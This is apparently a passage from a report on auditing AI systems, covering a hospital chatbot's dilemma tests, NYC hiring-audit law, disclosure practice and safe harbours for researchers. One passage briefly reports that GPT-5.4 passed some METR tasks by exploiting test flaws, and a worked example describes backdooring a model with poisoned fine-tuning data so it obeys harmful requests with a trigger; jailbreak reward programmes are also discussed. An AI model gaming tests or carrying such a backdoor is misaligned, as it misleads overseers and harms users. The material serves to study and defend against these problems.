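For a dilemma test, readers need the full wording of every case and of the chatbot's standing instructions, the results for each order of the options, and the number of repeats and refusals. They also need to know what counted as a good answer and who set that standard, by name or role. If another model graded the answers, the report should show how often its grades matched people's. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

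A finding about the hospital's chatbot might read:

> In November 2026 we gave version 2.4 of the chatbot 40 cases about patient confidentiality, using the hospital's own instructions. Each case had four wordings and two orders of the options, and the chatbot answered each of the eight versions five times. Its most common advice was the same in all eight versions of 31 cases and varied in the other nine. When we ran a single version of each case eight times, the advice varied in two cases. Clinicians, ethicists and patients wrote the marking criteria, on which the chatbot averaged 78 out of 100 and ten of the hospital's doctors averaged 81. The appendix contains every prompt and answer.

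The sentence "The chatbot's moral judgement is as sound as a doctor's" would be an overclaim. It leaves out the nine cases in which the advice varied, far more than repetition alone produced. It also extends a result about confidentiality to morality in general, although the auditors asked nothing about, say, end-of-life care. The scores of 78 and 81 depend on the marking criteria, and ten doctors from one hospital can't represent the profession.

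A summary can be short without overclaiming: "On confidentiality, the chatbot scored almost as well as ten of our doctors, but in nine of 40 cases its advice changed with the wording or order of the question."

### A finding about poisoned data

A poisoning report has to describe the assumed attacker, including which data they could change and what they wanted to achieve. It should give the amount of poisoned data in each test as both a number of records and a share of the dataset, along with the number of training runs and the results for unpoisoned models. If the auditor used a detector, the report should also give its false alarm rate and the number of clean models used to measure it. The auditor may have to leave a working trigger out of the public version.

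A finding might read:

> We assumed an attacker who could add examples to the fine-tuning data but could not change the training program. We fine-tuned copies of the chatbot's base model on the supplier's 20,000 examples plus 0, 50 or 250 poisoned ones, with three runs for each amount. With 250 poisoned examples (1.2% of the data), the copies obeyed 88% of harmful requests that contained the trigger (81% to 93% across the three runs). With 50 they obeyed 3%, and with none, 2%. Our detector flagged all three copies with 250 poisoned examples and 1 of 20 clean copies. It did not flag the hospital's own model.

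The auditor would be overclaiming to write "Nobody has poisoned the hospital's model." The detector caught all three backdoored models in the test, but with so few models the auditor can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 37% of backdoors of that kind. It may catch none of the other kinds. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since one false alarm in 20 clean models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%.

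The report could also exaggerate the danger by claiming that "anyone can take over the chatbot with 250 documents." The attacker in this test could write directly into the fine-tuning data, which few people can do. The auditors also attacked copies of the base model that lacked the filters used in the hospital.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Audit cards are modelled on documents that developers write about their own products. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its collection method and intended purpose. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card explains how a model works with the other parts of a system, though companies such as OpenAI also use the name for the long safety reports that accompany new models.

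For the hospital's chatbot, a datasheet might list the medical texts in the training data, a model card might give the model's error rates, and a system card might describe the filters and the document search. The audit card would describe the audit. Auditors can use the developer's documents as evidence, as Galdon Clavell does by starting with a model card that includes results for each protected group. They still have to check them, because the developer chose what to include.

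*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is NIST's draft of a voluntary standard for documenting datasets and models. It leaves out whole systems because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. It even excludes filters that check a model's output. The hospital's auditor would therefore have to describe the chatbot's filters, instructions and document sources without a template from this standard.

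### What developers and outsiders report about bias

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A vague mention earned 1 point, a result without enough detail to understand it earned 2, and a result with enough detail earned 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

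The comparison exaggerates the gap. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it had tested for bias. A developer's report, however, received a 0 for every subject it omitted. Reuel and colleagues, like Staufer and colleagues, scored only the reporting, not whether the tests were sound.

Developers' average scores for bias ranged from 2.0 for Google to 0.27 for Mistral, with Meta at 1.5, OpenAI at 1.47 and Anthropic at 1.22. Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias had declined. Meta had described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. An employee of one developer told the researchers that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The overall trend is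 less clear, because the quarterly average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last two quarters of the data.

Outsiders can learn some of what developers don't disclose by testing the models themselves, but only the developer can fully document where the training data came from. An auditor looking for poisoned data therefore depends much more on the developer's candour than an auditor testing for bias does.

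### New guidance in 2026

Several organisations published guidance on testing and reporting in 2026, but much of it was for tests of what a model can do. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which include most tests of bias and moral judgement. It also excludes adversarial testing, which includes many searches for backdoors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also does not cover claims about how models tend to behave. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide with a section on reporting, but only for automated benchmarks.

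OpenAI asks testers to state which claim a test was meant to support and to report anything that may have distorted the score. Its example is METR's tests of GPT-5.4, which seemed to show that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An auditor of bias or moral judgement who discards refusals or garbled answers should likewise report how many there were and what the result would be with them included.

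Medicine has its own reporting guidelines. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists several, including DECIDE-AI, which covers early studies of AI systems that support decisions. The auditor of a chatbot that advises doctors could use DECIDE-AI alongside an audit card. *Frontier Lag* also proposes its own checklist, VERSIO-AI, preferably as part of such guidelines rather than on its own.

### When the model changes or disappears

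Another auditor should be able to repeat the test, or at least check the calculations. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as temperature and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may be in the original papers but not in the databases and leaderboards the results came from.

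Even the model's name can be ambiguous. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The number in the second name identifies a particular version, while the other two names could refer to several. The version matters because an update can reverse a finding, as happened when Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from saving passengers to saving pedestrians.

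When a developer withdraws a model from its service, nobody outside the company can rerun the test unless they have a copy of the weights. They can still check the auditor's sorting and arithmetic if the auditor has saved:

- the exact version name and the date and time of every request
- every complete prompt, including standing instructions and settings, and every unedited answer
- the program that ran the test and analysed the results, with the versions of any software it relied on
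- the version and instructions of any model that graded the answers, along with its grades and the human grades used to check them

The grading model's developer may withdraw it too. An auditor can avoid this by grading with a model whose weights anyone can download, such as GPT-oss-120b, and keeping a copy.

Sometimes the test itself changes between audits. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken a change in the test for progress by the models. If an old model is no longer available, the auditor should present the old and new scores separately.

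*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system, and that the finding lapse when any of these changes materially. There is no agreed threshold for a material change yet, so the auditor has to set one and include it in the report. For the hospital, the confidentiality finding could lapse whenever the supplier replaces the model or the hospital edits the model's instructions, until somebody repeats the 40 cases.

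A finding that lapsed when the system was updated can still matter to people the old version affected. If version 3.2 of a hiring tool rejected an applicant in March, the applicant may need the audit's records for a complaint long after the employer has moved to version 4.

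## Publication required by law: New York City's hiring audits

New York City's government was the first to make employers publish bias audits of commercial hiring tools, so job applicants there can sometimes read an audit of the software that screened them. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody knows how many audits there should be.

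### What employers have to publish

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Software is covered if a company bases 60% of its decision on the software's score and 40% on an interview, but the same software can fall outside the law if the company swaps the weights.

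The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains the other conditions in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must be in a New York office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law covers screening at any stage after somebody applies, but not searching a résumé database for people to invite. The auditor needs no licence or approval from the city. Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company.

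The posted summary must give the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, and the source of the data. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, it must give the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. It must also give the number of people the tool assessed whose group is unknown. DCWP prohibits auditors from using inferred demographic data, such as guesses based on names and addresses.

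Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies as long as it publishes the figures. The employer may still be breaking anti-discrimination law, and DCWP refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 relies mainly on publicity. Applicants can avoid employers with bad results, and employers who want to avoid embarrassment have a reason to choose fairer tools.

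### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Publishing audits helps only if people can find them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates about their use of a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

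Most of the employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers had added some that they already knew had posted an audit. The sample was therefore not representative of the city's employers, and the additions would tend to raise the share with a posted audit. Even so, only about 5% had an audit that the public could find.

Wright and colleagues argue that the evidence can't show whether the other 95% were breaking the law. They call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have posted one. The employer might use no such software, or might have decided that its software doesn't carry enough weight in the decision for the law to apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or be breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied,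 and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

In a companion study, several auditors described clients who had declined to post audits of tools that the law covered. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

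An employer might hide a bad result partly because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. In a lawsuit, a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Because the law sets no pass mark, even a good result doesn't protect the employer. The federal plan to rescind the four-fifths guidelines reduces the threat from regulators but not from private lawsuits.

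### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 until early November 2024, and found 44 audit reports posted by 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so the 44 contained 116 separate audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

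The audits themselves were often incomplete or inconsistent:

| Problem | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No identifiable date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job for which the employer used the tool | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| No identifiable auditor | 3.4% |

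An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law compares every group with the most selected one. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of the reported ratios above 1 to disagreement about which groups are eligible to be the comparison group. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 60%, the next highest group has 50%, and a third has 42%. If the auditor ignores the small group when choosing the comparison, the third group's ratio is 42/50, or 0.84. Under the law's definition it is 42/60, or 0.70, so the choice of comparison group can move a result across the four-fifths line.

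Three-quarters of the reports used records of real decisions, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear which they used. The city has set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. One auditor invented applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of each group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. An audit using data like this can meet the publication requirement without providing any evidence about the tool.

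Audits of real decisions could be hard to interpret too. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in reports posted by different employers. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some analyses of HireVue tools. Pooled data, which the city allows, may explain the repeats, but the researchers could not always identify the cause.

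Old audits also disappeared. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, overwriting it. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies, but they still lost one report, which its publisher removed before they had checked their data. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

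### How bad the results were

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it isn't directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' finding that nine of 386 individual ratios were below 0.8. An audit can contain up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier study, and the ratios were independent, about 38% of audits with 20 ratios would have at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

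When they counted the results for sex, for race and for combinations of the two separately, a smaller share of these sets, 23%, included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% had no clear pattern. Some low ratios are probably due to chance in small groups, so the 53% figure is a reason to look more closely at many of these tools, but it doesn't show that half of them discriminate.

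Applicants whose race or sex wasn't recorded make the results even less certain. In several audits they far outnumbered the applicants whose group was known. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question and were rejected by the tool. If the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which still leaves many apparently good results in doubt. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8, and both describe what is possible given the data, not what probably happened. The worst case can't be true for every group at once.

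Some companies described their audits in ways that would have left most readers unaware of this. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard that relied entirely on test data marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the group was unknown for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

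### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where DCWP had found one.

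Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement. DCI had also produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including all those with silent duplicates.

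The 17 problems were potential violations, and the state's auditors did not establish that each one broke the law. The comparison shows that the city was reading audits too leniently, but because all 32 companies had published something, it can't show how many other employers should have published an audit and did not.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but when the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. An applicant who did get through would still have needed to know that the employer used a tool covered by the law, which outsiders often can't tell.

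DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and seldom looks for violations would see little evidence of them even if they were widespread. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It refused to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to commit to a full investigation of all the potential violations the state had identified.

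The city has since become more willing to act against companies. Samuel Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP early in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and urged companies to list their automated hiring tools.

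Stronger enforcement of this law therefore looks more likely than it did in 2025, though DCWP has to divide its attention between the law and pricing, subscriptions and other consumer issues. In August 2026 DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, had an online complaint form but no list of published audits. It still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

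### Did the law fail?

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book about hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an article by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The evidence supports her view where job seekers are concerned. The students were trained and were looking only for audits, yet they often ran out of time after clicking through nearly 20 pages. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits actually were. Wright and colleagues also judged that none of the reports explained the results well enough for an applicant to act on them. Even an applicant who understood the impact ratios could not compare them with figures for human screeners, because no law makes employers publish those.

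Some evidence suggests that the law changed employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping the tools reduces bias from software but may not reduce discrimination, because the people who replace the software may be more biased. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them.

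The strongest argument for the law is the public record it created. Before 2023, outsiders had no collection of audits in which different companies reported the same measure for the same groups. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random test data, the repeated results and the missing applicants only because employers had to publish something. But the audits could be compared only after six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, extracting the tables and putting them into a common format. The record also covers only employers who chose to publish, so it can't show whether hiring software in New York is fair or has become fairer.

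The law has so far largely failed to protect applicants, but it has been a useful experiment in compulsory auditing because most of the faults it exposed have fairly simple remedies.

### What a better law would require

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send all audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them on one website. Applicants could then find every audit in one place, and employers could not quietly withdraw bad results. US precedents include the Federal Audit Clearinghouse and the federal government's inventory of its own uses of AI.

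The register should keep every version of a report. Suppose an employer reports a ratio of 0.75 for one group in 2023 and replaces the report with one showing 0.85 in 2024. Readers need both reports to check whether the employer changed the tool, the data or only the comparison group.

A fixed format that software can read would make such comparisons much easier. Gerchick and colleagues propose that each report include an identifier and version number for the tool, the date of first use, and the period the data came from. Auditors would also explain how they combined data from different employers and calculate how far the missing applicants could change each ratio. A standard form with a compulsory box for each of these would have prevented many of the gaps in the New York audits. Such a form would not stop an auditor from entering invented scores, so the law also needs minimum standards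 for test data and an agency that checks the reports.

A register of audits would not solve null compliance by itself, because an employer missing from it might have no duty to file. Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion over whether the law applies by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register an audit before using a tool. With both rules in place, an investigator who found a tool in use without a registered audit would know that the employer had broken the law.

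The incentive to hide bad results is harder to remove. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even if it has to be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give employers a reason to fix or drop a biased tool. But a strict minimum of 0.8 would also penalise fair tools whose ratios fell below it by chance in small groups, so the rule should account for sample size. Another option is to protect employers from lawsuits over results they publish. That would encourage disclosure, but it could also take away evidence that rejected applicants need.

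A simpler remedy would be for auditors to file every completed audit directly with the agency, whatever the result. Some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and this remedy would have removed that choice.

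## Deciding what to publish, when and to whom

Outside New York City, the auditor and the auditee usually decide between themselves how much of a bias audit to publish. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* distinguishes conclusions that are fully public, partly public, or available only to the client. A private report can still lead to a fix. Amazon discovered that a tool it had built to analyse résumés was biased against women, and eventually shut it down. The public found out only when a Reuters reporter uncovered the story a few years later. In the meantime, other companies building similar tools couldn't learn from Amazon's mistake.

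### Who controls release

Two 2020 audits of hiring vendors show how much depends on the contract. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The software scored recorded interview answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked the candidates. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

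ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its report contains no measured impact ratio for any group, only a made-up example of how to calculate one. ORCAA also took the company's word for which fixes it had made.

One of those fixes shows why readers needed the figures. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human reviewers because they contained too little to score. Minority candidates' videos were set aside more often, largely because more of these candidates gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue closed this gap by scoring short answers automatically, but the report doesn't show whether those candidates then got lower scores than a human reviewer would have given.

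*ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) announced the audit on ORCAA's website and directed readers to HireVue to download the report. According to Brookings, HireVue had put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement, so readers had to accept the company's terms before they could check its press release against the report.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe a very different arrangement with pymetrics, a company that uses games to predict who will do well in a job. Northeastern University and the company signed a contract before the audit began, and the auditors later published it along with the budget. pymetrics could keep its source code, data and internal manuals secret. The auditors had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly. They let the company review drafts but kept the final say over the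 text. The company paid the university before learning the results, so payment couldn't depend on a favourable result.

The audit included a test of poisoned data. pymetrics trains each model partly on how a client's best employees play the games, so a dishonest client could invent 50 employees by having one person play 50 times. The company checks every model for bias on separate data that the client doesn't supply. Wilson and colleagues could not get a biased model past that check by manipulating the client's data. But the software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without running the check. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

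The audit was incomplete despite its open contract. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, and they did not test whether the games predicted job performance. Brookings points out that the auditors published no bias statistics for the finished models. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, though it states that they did not write or alter the results. The main advantage over the HireVue audit is that the auditors disclosed these limits, so readers can take them into account.

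The auditor and the client should agree on the terms of publication before testing starts, when neither knows who will benefit from secrecy. The contract should specify what the client can keep secret and for how long, and give the auditor the final say over the report. It should also let the auditor respond publicly if the client misdescribes the findings.

### Notice, replies and corrections

Auditors commonly show their findings to the auditee before publishing them. The notice period was 30 days for pymetrics. In security research it is usually 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

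*Gender Shades*, the 2018 study of face-analysis software, gave companies 52 days' notice before publication. Its authors sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii in December 2017, leaving out the companies' names so that none would learn the others' results. They published the version with names in February. By then IBM had updated its software, and the study's lead author presented IBM's new results alongside the original ones.

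A later disagreement with IBM shows why an audited company's reply should be published. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while a follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces its software classified with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors had counted every face it classified. A customer who sees both figures and the reason for the difference learns that the software is much more accurate when low-confidence results are left out.

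If the auditee's reply reveals a mistake in the audit, the auditor should correct the report, date the correction, send it to everyone who received the original and keep the earlier version available. A dispute about what the results mean is no reason to delay publication, because the auditee can argue for its interpretation in the reply.

Giving a company notice before publication also has a drawback, since a biased hiring tool goes on rejecting applicants while the auditor waits. Thirty days is usually enough for the company to check the facts of a bias finding. Retraining the model may take longer, but applicants and employers can use the warning before the retraining is finished.

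### What to hold back

The auditor can usually publish bias results in full, because an impact ratio doesn't help anyone attack the system. The main exception is a group so small that the figures could identify somebody. If a table shows that one Native American woman applied for a job and the tool rejected her, her colleagues may work out who she is. The auditor can combine or remove such counts in the public version and give the complete table to the regulator. In a matched-input test, the auditor may also want to keep some names and résumés secret, so that the developer can't adjust the model to those examples.

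Dilemma tests need more secrecy, because a model can learn the published answers. Suppose the hospital plans to repeat its 40 confidentiality cases after every update. It could publish ten, with every prompt and answer, and let an outside ethics committee inspect the other 30. If the chatbot's average score later rises from 78 to 95 on the published cases but stays at 78 on the secret ones, it has probably learned the published cases rather than how to give better advice. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. The auditor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret file, which would change if anyone altered the cases.

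A working backdoor calls for the most caution, since publishing the trigger would let anyone use it. The auditor should tell the hospital immediately, because it can switch the chatbot off without waiting for a new model. The supplier needs the trigger, the model version and the test results so that it can reproduce the problem, along with a date after which the auditor will warn the public. The public notice might read:

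> Version 2.4 of the model obeys harmful requests when a certain phrase is present. We told the supplier on 2 March. Version 2.5, released on 20 April, did not respond to the phrase in our tests. Hospitals using version 2.4 should replace it. We are withholding the phrase because some hospitals still use that version.

If the auditor withholds the trigger, readers can't check the finding themselves. A second auditor could confirm it privately, and the notice could name that auditor. If anyone can download the model's weights, old copies may stay in use for years, so the auditor may have to keep the trigger secret long after the supplier has fixed its own version. If attackers are already using the backdoor, the auditor should warn the public before the deadline, without revealing the trigger.

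### Finding the right people to tell

In what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells whoever can fix it, keeps the details secret for an agreed period and then publishes them. This works less smoothly for AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so there may be no clear line between a working system and a compromised one. Users of an online service often can't tell which version they are using, and the flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the company changes the model.

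One flaw can also affect many companies' models. A poisoned popular dataset, for example, may affect every developer who trains on it. The organisations that receive reports don't normally pass them on, so the finder has to contact each developer separately.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only two of the 12 included a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent. Many programmes that reward people for finding AI flaws exclude bias, so an auditor who finds bias in a hiring tool may have to contact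 the vendor directly.

Longpre and colleagues built a free tool called FLARE-AI that creates one report and can send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. It has six required fields and doesn't store the report centrally. They consulted 49 experts on the design, but had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Protecting the people who report

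Auditors who work without the company's permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited many of the tests that safety researchers need to run, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The safe-harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

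The proposal asks companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as respecting users' privacy and reporting flaws promptly. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, with an independent appeal if a company does so anyway. Neither would protect a researcher from criminal charges, which only a government can rule out.

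Companies may worry that criminals will pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused a flaw would lose it. This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether someone asking for dangerous information is a researcher. They also suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, which would help but could exclude people without such connections.

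In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Its chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can choose whether to adopt the safe harbour.

Even companies that welcome reports may restrict what researchers can publish. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks that produce information about weapons of mass destruction. Participants must sign nondisclosure agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. Keeping the dangerous output secret is reasonable, but a permanent ban on revealing that the flaw existed mainly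 protects the company's reputation.

Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on other systems. Anyone can submit one without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like other programmes to work this way. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they have experience of the problem and would benefit from better terms.

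### Whether publication changes anything

*Gender Shades* is the best-known case in which companies improved their products after an audit named them. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated its test in August 2018 on the three original companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The software, which had to identify the sex of people in photographs, made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and generally the fewest on lighter-skinned men. The table shows the gap in error rate between each company's best and worst groups.

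| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, so the companies had not made the software fairer by making it worse for everyone else.

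The comparison has a weakness: nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved, from a worse starting point. But to match even the smallest improvement among the named companies, Kairos would have needed a 2017 error rate of about 40% for darker-skinned women, and Amazon about 49%, which is close to guessing. The worst of the named companies was at about 35%. The named companies therefore probably improved more, although this doesn't prove that naming them was the reason.

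Five companies are too few to rule out other explanations, and Raji and Buolamwini did not choose at random which ones to name. The named companies may already have been planning updates, or may have had more money or better data. The private notice may have mattered as much as the publicity, since IBM had new results ready on the day of the public launch. A stronger study would test all the companies, name a random half and then test them all again. But the researchers would have to conceal known faults in the other half's products from the public, which would be hard to justify.

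The improvement may also be narrow. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the published paper explained how to recreate the set, so they could have tuned their software to similar pictures. The industry also still had the problem in a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. A later US government study of 189 algorithms found that false matches in this task were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, depending on the algorithm.

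Campaigners and politicians cited *Gender Shades* when they called for limits on police use of face recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. These decisions came during mass protests for racial equality, so the audit's effect on them is impossible to measure.

### A government report that nobody released

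Public bodies can also withhold findings. In autumn 2024, outside researchers took part in a US government red-teaming exercise and wrote a report on the weaknesses they found. One participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report was never published.

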